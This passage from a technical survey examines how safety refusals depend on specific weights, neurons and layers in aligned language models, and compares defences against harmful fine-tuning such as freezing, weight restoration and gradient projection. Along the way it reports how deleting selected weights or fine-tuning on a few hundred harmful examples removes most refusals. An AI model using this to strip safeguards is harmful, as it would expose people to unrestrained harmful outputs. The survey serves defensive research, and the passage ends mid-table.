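Wanda, another pruning score, replaces the gradient with activations:

Wanda = |w| × ‖x‖

Here x lists the values that the weight multiplies, one for each token of the answers. A weight of 0.5 whose inputs have norm 10 scores 5, and a weight of 2 whose inputs have norm 1 scores 2. The score estimates how much deleting the weight would change the output of its matrix. It takes less compute than SNIP because it needs no backward pass, but it doesn't measure whether the changed output affects the refusal.

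### Setting aside the weights that general ability needs

A model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it, so many weights with high safety scores also matter for other tasks. When Wei and colleagues deleted the top-scoring weights from Llama-2-7B-chat, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. The deletion had broken the model as a whole, since guessing would score about 0.375 (three of the tasks have two options and the others usually have four).

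They therefore score every weight twice, once on refusals and once on ordinary Alpaca instructions. They take the top q% for safety and discard any weight that is also in the top p% for general ability. They do this separately for each row of a weight matrix, which holds the weights that produce one output value. Here is an invented row of six weights:

| Weight | Value | Safety gradient | Safety score | General gradient | General score |
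|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| F | −1.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

With p and q both at 50, the top half for safety is A, B and C, and the top half for general ability is A, C and D. Removing the weights that appear in both leaves only B in the safety region. If p is lowered to cover only the top third, the general set shrinks to A and D, and C joins B in the safety region. E has the largest safety gradient in the row but isn't selected because the weight itself is so small. A has the highest safety score even though deleting it would change the safety loss by about −0.60, making the refusal more likely. SNIP ignores the sign of this change, so it cannot separate weights that support refusals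 from weights that work against them.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, with p = q = 5, the method selected 2.41% of the weights. Deleting them raised the attack success rate from 0% to 92% and lowered accuracy to 0.51. Wei and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, but it is about a third of the model's margin over guessing. They count any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of the 92% could be incoherent text. When they deleted only 0.86% of the weights, accuracy stayed at 0.58 and the model answered just 6% of plain harmful prompts. Small deletions still weakened safety against deliberate attacks. On the 13-billion-parameter version, after they deleted 0.93% of the weights, an attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt succeeded 92% of the time, up from 0%.

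Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, found the same pattern for neurons, which they define as whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. (Wei and colleagues use "neuron" for a single weight.) Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measure how far the hidden state moves when they switch off each neuron, and select the neurons that exceed a threshold on every harmful prompt in their set. Switching off the selected neurons, about 0.5% of those in Llama-2-7B-chat, raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2%, compared with 6.0% for the same number of random neurons. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the average score on a knowledge test and a mathematics test by less than two points, so general damage cannot explain the loss of safety. *SafeNeuron* (2026) cites this reliance on a few neurons as one reason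 alignment is fragile.

Deleting weights can show that refusals depend on them, but those weights may serve a more basic function that refusals need. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) instead used activation patching, which replaces the activity of chosen neurons during a run and measures how the model's behaviour changes. About 5% of neurons, chosen by the paper's own method, accounted for over 90% of the effect of safety alignment. Neurons chosen by the methods of Wei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues were not effective in this test.

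### Freezing scattered weights

If refusals depend on a few weights, the obvious defence is to freeze those weights while training the rest on the customer's data. Elastic Weight Consolidation is a milder option that only penalises changes to important weights. Wei and colleagues tried freezing on Llama-2-7B-chat, with ordinary Alpaca examples as the customer's data. The attack success rates were as follows.

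| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing clearly helped only when the user submitted ten examples. With 100 examples, it barely helped even when two-thirds of the weights were frozen, which still left about two billion weights trainable.

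Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. For example, a row could have weights 2 and 1, which give an output of 3 when both inputs are 1. If the first weight is frozen, training can still bring the output to 0 by changing the second from 1 to −2. When the frozen weights are scattered through the model, almost every row has unfrozen weights that can compensate in this way.

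### Freezing a block of middle layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, instead freeze a continuous block of layers, which they choose without using gradients. They first compare the last token's hidden states at each layer for pairs of prompts. In the early layers, a harmless and a harmful prompt differ about as much as two harmless ones. Starting somewhere in the middle layers, the harmless and harmful prompts differ more than two harmless ones do, and this gap later levels off. Three of the four models they studied have public versions from before alignment, and none of those versions showed the gap.

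They then adjust the edges of the block by multiplying its weights by a constant and counting refusals on 721 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Strengthening the layers that handle safety should produce more of these mistaken refusals. Llama-2-7B-chat refused 169 of the prompts before scaling. The count peaked at 297 when they scaled layers 6 to 14 by 1.15, and it was lower when they moved either edge.

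Their defence, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), freezes this block and trains everything else. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with freezing an equal share of weights chosen by the method of Wei and colleagues. After training on thousands of ordinary examples, the models answered these percentages of 520 harmful prompts:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Scattered weights frozen | Middle layers frozen |
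|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.77 | 44.42 | 43.65 | 9.62 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 1.35 | 10.58 | 12.69 | 2.88 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 3.27 | 18.27 | 17.69 | 5.58 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.77 | 40.00 | 38.46 | 7.12 |

SPPFT prevented most of the damage on all four models, and performance on the customer's task hardly changed. It also limited the damage when every training answer began with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, the answer is", a format that teaches the model to comply. In that test, the attack success rate rose by an average of 2.84 points with SPPFT and 58.03 points without it.

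SPPFT was less effective against openly harmful data. With 50 harmful examples added to 1,000 ordinary ones, it reduced the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-chat from 26.0% to 7.9%. With 200, it reduced the rate only from 93.5% to 68.3%. Lisa, the defence that acts during the user's fine-tuning, did worse at both levels, with rates of 20.7% and 80.3%. Freezing the middle layers therefore increases the amount of harmful data an attacker needs, but an attacker who can upload 200 harmful examples can still remove most of the model's refusals.

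### Why the freezing results differ

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, describe the literature as divided on whether freezing preserves safety. They report that Li, Yao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found that it does, while Wei and colleagues found the opposite.

Zhao and colleagues describe their defence, RSN-Tune, as extra safety training that the provider carries out before the customer's fine-tuning. It trains only the safety neurons that general tasks do not also use, in the hope that later fine-tuning will mostly change other neurons. After training on GSM8K, the harmful score of Llama-2-7B-chat was 26.0 with RSN-Tune and 41.0 without it. For Mistral-7B-Instruct the figures were 41.0 and 79.0. These gains are partial, and they come from choosing where to apply safety training, so they provide little evidence either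 way about whether freezing works.

The two groups that did freeze weights used attacks of very different strength. On the same Llama-2 model, Wei and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 94% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, while Li, Yao and colleagues measured only 10.58% after thousands. SPPFT might have failed against the stronger attack. But the difference in strength cannot explain why freezing scattered weights failed, because that also failed against the weaker attack. Averaged over the four models, the attack success rate rose by 25.3 points with the scattered weights frozen and by 25.5 points with nothing frozen. Li, Yao and colleagues thus replicated the 2024 result on scattered weights and extended it to three more models.

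The results therefore conflict much less than the summary suggests. Freezing scattered high-scoring weights failed for both groups, while the only group that tried freezing a block of middle layers found that it worked. Li, Yao and colleagues think the scattered weights may serve general understanding more than safety. The arrangement of the frozen weights could matter just as much. Training cannot change how a fully frozen block maps inputs to outputs, so any compensation has to happen in the layers before and after it. Location seems to matter too, since Li, Yao and colleagues report that freezing other continuous blocks did not preserve safety. Freezing scattered weights only within the middle layers would help separate the two explanations. If protection disappeared, compensation within those layers would be the likelier cause.

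Li, Su and colleagues speculate that other neurons may take over the work of a frozen region, which they call "functional compensation", but they did not test this. The deletion experiments suggest that compensation cannot happen instantly, because switching off 0.5% of neurons removed most refusals. It would have to be learned during fine-tuning, which fits the result that freezing helped after ten examples but hardly at all after 100.

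Li, Su and colleagues also tried to reproduce the search for safety layers. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts appeared in the same place with ten different sets of harmful prompts, but they could not reproduce the exact edges of the block. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so they used GPT-4 as a judge. The peak moved or disappeared when they changed the test prompts. They did not repeat the fine-tuning experiments, so their findings do not overturn the SPPFT results, but there is little reason to trust a boundary at layer 14 over one a few layers away. The weights chosen by SNIP and Wanda also change with the data used to score them.

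### Restoring weights after fine-tuning

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, let the customer's training run normally and repair the model afterwards. Their method works on LoRA weights and needs no further training once the provider has aligned the model. It starts by building a reference model that is safer than the aligned one. The provider keeps two versions of the LoRA weights, W₀ from supervised training on safe answers and Wₐ from a later stage that trains the model to prefer safe answers over harmful ones. The reference continues in the same direction:

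Wₑ = Wₐ + β(Wₐ − W₀)

The default β is 0.9. If a weight moved from 0.10 to 0.14 between the two versions, its value in the reference is 0.14 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.176.

NLSR then selects safety weights in the reference model. For each LoRA matrix, it computes a lower-rank approximation that changes the layer's outputs on safe answers as little as possible, and selects the 20% of entries with the largest values. In each layer, it compares the selected weights in the customer's model with those in the reference, using the cosine similarity of the weights, not gradients. NLSR is more likely to repair layers with low similarity, since these have changed most. In the layers it repairs, it overwrites the selected weights with the reference values and leaves the others unchanged.

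Yi and colleagues tested NLSR on Llama-3-8B with 1,000 SST2 examples and harmful ratios from 0.01 to 0.3. The average harmful score was 61.1 without a defence and 22.8 with NLSR, and accuracy on the sentiment task did not fall. Vaccine, which perturbs every layer during alignment, gave no protection in the same test, with a score of 61.9. NLSR was less effective on Qwen2-7B, where it reduced the score from 56.3 to 36.4 at a harmful ratio of 0.05.

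They also ran the control that is missing for T-Vaccine, by replacing their selection method with others, including a random choice:

| Weights restored | Harmful score | Selection time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | – |
| Random | 46.1 | – |
| Wanda | 31.4 | 122.1 |
| SNIP | 30.1 | 386.6 |
| NLSR's own selection | 20.4 | 196.3 |

Choosing weights by a safety score clearly beat choosing them at random, but using gradients helped very little. The best selection method in the table uses no gradient. SNIP, which uses gradients, took three times as long as Wanda and scored only 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

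The amplified reference was also important. On AG News, the harmful score was 55.7 without repair, 44.4 when Yi and colleagues repaired the model without amplification, and 29.9 with amplification. The main results give 19.7 for what appear to be the same settings, so differences of ten points need caution. Still, restoring the selected weights to their ordinary aligned values seems to have undone only about a fifth of the harm. This is consistent with the finding that freezing scattered weights fails, since freezing also holds them at their aligned values. Most of NLSR's benefit appears to come from moving those weights further towards safety than they were before the customer's training.

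## Comparing gradient directions by cosine

The cosine between the gradients of two losses shows whether they pull the weights in the same direction. SNIP cannot show this because it scores a weight by its effect on a single loss. Researchers have used the gradient cosine to find weights whose gradients are similar across different unsafe prompts, and to detect training steps in which the user data would undo the model's safety.

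### Finding weights that react alike to unsafe prompts

In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) use the cosine to detect harmful prompts. Their method was not built to defend fine-tuning, but it is a clear example of choosing weights by gradient direction. They pair each prompt with the answer "Sure" and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat. Training on an unsafe prompt with this answer would weaken refusals, so they expect the gradients of different unsafe prompts to point in similar directions in the weights that matter for safety.

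The method needs only four reference prompts. Two are unsafe, such as a request for fake news, and two are safe, such as a request for a cake recipe. GradSafe cuts every gradient matrix into its rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices. For each slice it averages the gradients of the two unsafe prompts to get a reference r, and computes

gap = (mean cosine of unsafe prompts with r) − (mean cosine of safe prompts with r)

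A slice with unsafe cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 and safe cosines of −0.3 and −0.2 has a gap between the two averages of 0.85 − (−0.25) = 1.10. GradSafe keeps the slices with a gap above 1, about 200,000 in total (11.78% of the rows and 3.53% of the columns). Since no cosine exceeds 1, a slice can be kept only if the safe prompts' average cosine is negative.

A strict threshold makes sense because GradSafe compares each unsafe prompt with a reference that includes that prompt. Two equally long gradients at right angles each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average, so a slice can have a gap of about 0.7 even if the unsafe prompts share no pattern. This may be why more than half of the rows and almost three-quarters of the columns had gaps above 0.5.

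GradSafe judges a new prompt by pairing it with "Sure", averaging the cosines over the kept slices, and flagging the prompt if the average exceeds 0.25. Xie and colleagues evaluated this score by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. A perfect ranking gets 1, and chance level equals the share of harmful prompts. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, GradSafe scored 0.755 and Llama Guard, a moderation model trained on about 10,000 examples, scored 0.635. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous, GradSafe scored 0.936 and Llama Guard scored 0.889.

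The choice of unsafe reference prompts matters more than the choice of safe ones. When Xie and colleagues drew two unsafe prompts at random from a pool of ten, the XSTest result averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042, compared with 0.932 when they used all ten. Changing the safe prompts changed the result by only a few thousandths.

The signal also depends on the model's alignment. On Llama-2 before alignment, the XSTest result fell to 0.574, not far above the chance level of 0.44. A customer's model that no longer refuses harmful requests might therefore give unreliable scores too, so a provider would do better to compute them with the original aligned model.

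Xie and colleagues suggest using GradSafe to screen user data before fine-tuning, but they did not test this. One obstacle is that GradSafe replaces the example's own answer with "Sure", so it would flag a harmful prompt even when the customer has paired it with a refusal, and such examples protect safety.

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) extends this detector. It uses 20 reference prompts, ten safe and ten unsafe, and computes one score with the answer "Sure" and another with "Sorry". It flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds, and then forces the answer to begin with a refusal. Like the original detector, it protects a model in use and does not defend against harmful fine-tuning.

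The second score had mixed results compared with GradSafe. On XSTest, false alarms fell from 32 to 15 (7.11% to 3.33% of all prompts), but the number of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 190 to 182 out of 200. On ToxicChat, false alarms rose from about 79 to 129 (1.55% to 2.54% of all prompts), while the number of harmful prompts caught rose from 243 to 266 out of 366. Requiring a second score cannot by itself add false alarms, so the increase must come from other changes, such as the thresholds or the larger set of reference prompts.

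Once the system flags a prompt, the forced refusal is reliable even if someone has since fine-tuned the model, as Chiniya and colleagues claim. But the detector relies on the model's gradients, and GradSafe's failure on the unaligned model suggests that fine-tuning could stop the detector from flagging harmful prompts.

### Removing the part of the update that opposes safety

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, apply the cosine to fine-tuning itself. At each step they compute the user gradient g_u from a batch of user data and the safety gradient g_s from a batch of alignment data. If the sum of products g_u · g_s is negative, the two conflict, and SafeGrad replaces the user gradient with

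g_u′ = g_u − (g_u · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) g_s

This removes the part of g_u that points directly against g_s. If the sum is zero or positive, SafeGrad leaves the user gradient unchanged. In both cases it then adds ρ times the safety gradient (ρ = 1 by default) and updates the weights with the result.

Take a user gradient of (4, −3) and a safety gradient of (0, 2). Their sum of products is −6 and their cosine is −0.6. Since ‖g_s‖² = 4, the fraction in the formula is −1.5, and subtracting −1.5 × (0, 2) gives (4, 0). The effect of a small step of size η depends on what the provider does:

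| Update | Gradient used | Change in safety loss | Change in user loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data only | (4, −3) | +6η | −25η |
| Plain sum of both gradients | (4, −1) | +2η | −19η |
| SafeGrad | (4, 2) | −4η | −10η |

Adding the safety gradient without the correction is not enough here, because the user gradient outweighs it. SafeGrad lowers both losses, but the user's task improves more slowly.

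Yi, Li and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 between the two gradients when the user data contained no harmful examples. The cosine fell to −0.05 at a harmful ratio of 0.25, −0.09 at 0.5, −0.13 at 0.75 and −0.16 when every example was harmful. They then tested the defence on Gemma-3-4B-IT with 1,000 user examples, mostly SST2, and 100 alignment examples. Among the defences they compared, SafeInstr mixes the alignment data into the user data, and PTST leaves the model's safety instruction out during fine-tuning and restores it afterwards. The harmful scores were as follows.

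| Defence | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.90 | 51.00 | 53.00 | 54.10 | 53.80 |
| Lisa | 13.10 | 26.80 | 36.50 | 43.30 | 44.50 |
| SafeInstr | 3.10 | 16.70 | 24.20 | 32.70 | 37.50 |
| PTST | 3.70 | 7.30 | 13.60 | 14.20 | 19.70 |
| SafeGrad | 3.30 | 3.90 | 4.30 | 4.40 | 4.20 |

SafeGrad's harmful score hardly changed as the harmful ratio rose, while every other defence got much worse. Its average accuracy was 93.71%, compared with 94.29% without a defence. It also worked on other models, with average harmful scores of 2.92 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 5.78 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tests stop at a harmful ratio of 0.25, so they do not cover customer datasets that are mostly harmful.

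It is less clear that removing the conflict produces these scores. At a cosine of −0.05, the part that SafeGrad removes is only 5% as long as the user gradient. SafeGrad also changes the safety loss, replacing training on written refusals with a penalty on differences between the next-token probabilities of the model in training and those of the original aligned model (the KL divergence). At a harmful ratio of 0.2, the harmful score was 4.40 with this loss and 11.70 with training on refusals. With only ten alignment examples and the default ratio of 0.1, the scores were 4.60 and 31.50.

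The main experiments don't test this loss without the projection, which would isolate the projection's effect. The closest comparison is with SafeInstr, which uses ordinary refusals and no projection. It scored 32.70, while SafeGrad with ordinary refusals scored 11.70. But SafeGrad also gives the alignment data more weight, because it computes a separate safety gradient at every step, and this may account for some of the gap. The better loss also raises SafeGrad's memory use multiplied by training time to 27.71 GB-hours, compared with 14.43 with ordinary refusals and 7.32 for undefended training.

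When the two gradients conflict, a method must choose which one to alter. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) choose at random in *NeuronGuard*, a defence against jailbreaks and attacks that switch off neurons. They say that the two objectives then always progress in directions that do not oppose each other. The example above contradicts this. If the safety gradient is altered, it becomes (0.96, 1.28), the combined update is (4.96, −1.72), and the safety loss rises by 3.44η. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) deliberately puts general ability first by removing from the safety gradient, during safety training, any component along directions that matter for other tasks.

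### Safety gradients that use few directions

SafeGrad protects a single direction at each step. Zhang and colleagues asked how many directions safety gradients actually occupy. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a gradient matrix into separate directions and orders them by how much of the gradient each accounts for. The ten largest directions accounted for these shares of the gradient's squared size:

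| Model | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 32% | 40% |

Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that safety depends on a few directions. Part of the contrast may come from the length and variety of the texts. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token, and each term contributes at most one direction, so short texts can produce only a few. Refusals are usually shorter and more alike than worked solutions to maths problems. Testing gradients from short, repetitive but harmless answers would show how much of the contrast comes from these differences.

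They also tracked the cosine between safety and user gradients while training the Llama model. It was strongly negative for harmful data. For maths and code, it fluctuated around zero but was negative more often than positive. They give this as the reason harmless data erode safety.

SafeGrad reports a cosine of 0.02 for harmless data, which suggests little conflict with safety, whereas Gao and colleagues found conflict in a large fraction of steps even on SST2. The two groups used different models and tasks, and a single figure close to zero does not rule out many steps with a negative cosine. Gao and colleagues' safety loss also trains the model to refuse with its main safety neurons switched off. Whether harmless data conflict with safety therefore seems to depend on the data, the model and the definition of the safety loss.

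Zhang and colleagues used these findings to build a defence called safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). It computes the safety gradient from one example, a question about bypassing safety checks paired with a refusal. The main directions from one example overlapped with those from a full batch by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the user and safety gradients conflict, SPF removes the parts of the user gradient that lie along the largest safety directions. Removing 10 to 20 directions worked best. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, removing 10 takes away only 0.24% of the gradient's dimensions. Unlike SafeGrad, SPF does not add the safety gradient to the update.

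After five passes over 100 harmful examples, SPF brought the attack success rate back almost to where it was before training:

| Model | Before training | No defence | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% |

SPF's drawbacks were small. The Llama model solved 84.7% of the maths problems with SPF and 84.9% without it. In a test that mixed maths and harmful data, SPF increased training time from 1.26 to 1.61 GPU hours.

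After maths training with SPF, Mistral's attack success rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8%. Zhang and colleagues explain that SPF keeps the steps in which the user gradient agrees with the safety gradient, so the model can become safer as it learns. The drop is surprisingly large for maths problems, whose gradients have a cosine near zero with the safety gradient, and other groups should try to reproduce it. The main experiments also lack a test that removes ten random directions, which would show whether it matters that the removed directions are safety directions.

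SafeGrad and SPF both correct the gradient and then pass it to AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each entry and mixes in earlier gradients, so the model does not move exactly along the corrected gradient. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 1) and the corrected user gradient is (1, −1), at a right angle to it. If the optimiser doubles the second entry, the update uses (1, −2) instead and the safety loss rises by η. SPF's formal analysis assumes plain gradient descent, so it does not cover this effect.

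### How small a cosine is in billions of dimensions

Random directions become almost perpendicular as the number of dimensions grows, so a cosine of −0.05, which would be negligible in two dimensions, may not be negligible in a large model. If two gradients have d random entries of typical size 1, the products in the numerator mostly cancel and leave a sum of about √d. The product of the two lengths is about d, so the cosine is typically about √d / d = 1/√d, with either sign.

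| Weights compared | d | Typical cosine of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| One row of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 4,096 | 0.016 |
| A LoRA addition with 8.4 million weights | 8.4 million | 0.0003 |
| A whole model | 7 billion | 0.00001 |

By this standard, SafeGrad's −0.05 is large in magnitude, well over 100 times the random level for a LoRA addition with millions of weights. Random variation between batches can also hide a much stronger conflict. Suppose two gradients contain exactly opposite signals, and each also contains independent noise three times as long as its signal. The cosine between the signals is −1, but the measured cosine between the gradients is about −1/(1 + 9) = −0.1.

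Real gradients are not random, so 1/√d is only a lower bound on the cosine to expect from unrelated data. Gradients from different texts can agree because the texts share a format or an answer. When Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe with the whole gradient as one vector, they looked at the distribution of cosines and set the threshold at 0.4, far above any random level. One likely reason for such a high threshold is that GradSafe pairs every prompt with the same answer, "Sure". Using the whole gradient lowered the area under the curve on ToxicChat from 0.755 to 0.633, so much of GradSafe's advantage came from comparing only selected slices.

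A provider who wants to use a whole-model cosine needs reference levels measured on real data. The cosine between the safety gradient and gradients from unrelated harmless text would show what value to expect without any special conflict. The cosine between gradients from two batches of alignment data would show how much agreement remains despite noise. SafeGrad and SPF use neither reference and test only the sign. When the true cosine is close to zero, noise can determine the sign, so the correction switches on and off almost at random. SafeGrad removes very little in such cases, so this does little harm, but SPF removes the same set of directions however weak the conflict is.

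A small cosine at the start of training does not guarantee safety later. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that, in a model with n weights, about k/n of a random update's squared length would fall within a small set of k safety directions. For 100 directions in a 7-billion-weight model, that is roughly one part in 70 million. If harmless fine-tuning behaved like a random update, it would almost never damage safety.

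Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to curvature. The user gradient changes as the weights move, so training can move them along the safety directions even if the first step avoids those directions. Under their assumptions, this movement grows at least with the square of training time, and the safety loss grows with the square of the movement. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by at least 16. The result applies only early in training and assumes that the model starts perfectly aligned.

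They conclude that projection defences deal only with the starting point. This criticism applies most strongly to methods that fix the safety directions once. SafeGrad and SPF recompute the safety gradient at every step, so they can adjust as the training path bends. But they still correct only for the slope of the safety loss, and the formal bound for SPF allows that loss to rise slightly at each step because of curvature.

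Gradient conflict may not be the main cause of damage from harmless data. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict is sufficient but not necessary for this damage, because examples without strongly conflicting gradients also broke safety. They find that harmless fine-tuning concentrates the curvature of the safety loss in late layers, and argue that this disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. If they are right, a model could still lose some of its refusals even if a defence removed every conflict it detected.

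### Three quantities called cosine similarity

Papers use the term "cosine similarity" for three different comparisons, and a threshold for one has no meaning for the others:

| Quantities compared | When | Example | What a low cosine indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | At one point in training, or for one prompt | GradSafe, SafeGrad | Two losses call for unrelated or opposite changes |
| Hidden states | While the model reads two prompts | The search for safety layers | The layer represents the prompts differently |
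| Weight updates | After training | Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE | Training changed the layer in directions that alignment did not favour |

The sign of the cosine also depends on whether the safety gradient is compared with the user gradient or with the weight update, because training moves weights against the gradient. If the user gradient has a cosine of −0.6 to the safety gradient, the resulting weight update has a cosine of +0.6, and both numbers describe the same harmful step.

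Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use neither gradients nor data. For each weight matrix that LoRA modifies, they subtract the weights of the unaligned base model from those of the aligned model and call the difference V. After the customer's training, they multiply the LoRA update ΔW by

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped and ‖V‖ is the length of all its entries taken as one vector. The product CΔW emphasises the directions in which alignment changed the weights most. If the cosine between ΔW and CΔW is below a threshold, Safe LoRA replaces the update with CΔW.

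Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 dialogue summarisation examples and 100 harmful ones. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA changed 7 of the 64 updates, and the attack success rate fell from 45.45% to 8.79%. The summaries were almost as good as without the defence. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Safe LoRA had to change about 35% of the updates and only halved the rate, from 20.61% to 10.30%.

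Part of the benefit may come from shrinking the updates rather than turning them towards safety. Hsu and colleagues use C as a fast substitute for an exact projection, but halving every entry of V also halves C, whereas an exact projection would stay the same. If V is small, CΔW can be much smaller than ΔW without any change in the cosine. When they trained the Llama-2 model on 100 harmful examples alone and changed every update, its attack success rate was 3.03%, the same as before training, as one would expect if the defence had mostly erased the update. Rescaling CΔW to the length of ΔW would separate the two explanations.

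*SafeMERGE* (2025) uses a similar test for each layer. According to *AlignMerge* (2025), the method keeps the customer's update in layers that pass and reverts to a safety model in those that fail. The threshold needs tuning for each model. The *SafeMERGE* experiments with Safe LoRA on Llama and Qwen models searched values from 0.1 to 1.0. *AlignMerge* criticises the threshold as a rule of thumb and the cosine for treating all weights alike, although the model's answers are much more sensitive to some weights than to others. The objection about weights also applies to an unweighted cosine between gradients.

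## Finding the training examples that erode safety

SafeGrad corrects each training step after a damaging batch has arrived. A provider could instead find the damaging examples beforehand and either remove them from the user data or give them less weight. Both approaches need a score for every example. Researchers have based such scores on the direction of an example's gradient, the gradient's norm, or hidden states.

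### Similarity to harmful examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, audited ordinary instruction datasets for examples that look harmless to a person but resemble harmful data to the model. One version of their method compares hidden states and another compares gradients. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, describe the gradient version, which they call Bi-Anchoring. It computes an example's gradient from the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer, and scores the example by

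score = (similarity to harmful reference gradients) − (similarity to safe reference gradients)

An example with similarities of 0.30 and 0.10 scores 0.20, and a filter removes the examples with the highest scores.

The examples that the audit flagged in Alpaca were mostly answers in list form, and fine-tuning on them made the model less safe. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on Llama-2-7B-chat with the hidden-state version. The harmful score rose from 0% to 40.67% after fine-tuning on 100 flagged examples, compared with 75.00% after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful ones.

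However, similarity to harmful data does not capture all of the risk. Hsiung and colleagues found that harmless Alpaca examples that closely resembled one another did even more damage, with a harmful score of 56.33%. They think the model overfits to such a narrow set and loses its earlier alignment. A filter that scores each example separately cannot detect this risk, because it comes from the similarity among the examples.

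Their main experiment tested whether similarity between the user data and the provider's alignment data affects safety. They aligned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 safe answers chosen to be either as similar as possible to the later user data or as different as possible. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the harmful score was 44.67% with the similar alignment data and 39.67% with the dissimilar data. On a set of dialogue summaries, the scores were 39.00% and 35.67%. The amount of alignment data mattered more, as using all 7,774 safe answers lowered the scores to 32.33% on Alpaca and 29.67% on the summaries. In a smaller test with 1,000 safe answers, choosing them at random gave a higher harmful score on Alpaca than choosing the most similar ones (56.33% against 48.33%), so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

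### Keeping examples with a moderate gradient norm

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores examples by the size of the gradient and ignores its direction. The method needs no harmful data or alignment data. In each batch of user data, it drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch mean, which removes about a third of the batch. It then computes the gradient norm of each remaining example and trains only on those closest to the median norm, keeping a fifth of the original batch by default.

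Take an invented batch of ten examples:

| Example | Loss | Gradient norm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | Not computed | Dropped, loss too low |
| B | 1.4 | 1.5 | Not selected |
| C | 1.6 | 2.0 | Not selected |
| D | 1.8 | 3.0 | Not selected |
| E | 2.0 | 3.6 | Selected |
| F | 2.2 | 4.4 | Selected |
| G | 2.4 | 5.5 | Not selected |
| H | 2.6 | 9.0 | Not selected |
| I | 3.0 | 15.0 | Not selected |
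| J | 5.8 | Not computed | Dropped, loss too high |

The mean loss is 2.3 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the method keeps examples with losses between 0.9 and 3.7. The median norm of the eight remaining examples is (3.6 + 4.4) / 2 = 4.0. The method selects a fifth of the original ten examples, so the model trains on E and F, the two with norms closest to the median. Selecting the highest norms would give H and I instead, and selecting the lowest would give B and C.

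To test whether the norm predicts damage, Bach and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly, a public set of 15,000 harmless instructions, by gradient norm on the original aligned model. They trained separately on the 3,000 examples with the highest norms, 3,000 random ones, and the 3,000 closest to the median. They measured attack success on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, with Llama Guard as judge. They also computed a robustness score called VISAGE, which shifts the weights in 100 random directions and averages how far the attack success rate stays below 100%. A higher score means the model keeps refusing more reliably when its weights are shifted.

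| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B attack success | Qwen2.5-7B VISAGE | LLaMA-3.1-8B attack success | LLaMA-3.1-8B VISAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 2.1% | 78.5 | 3.2% | 67.7 |
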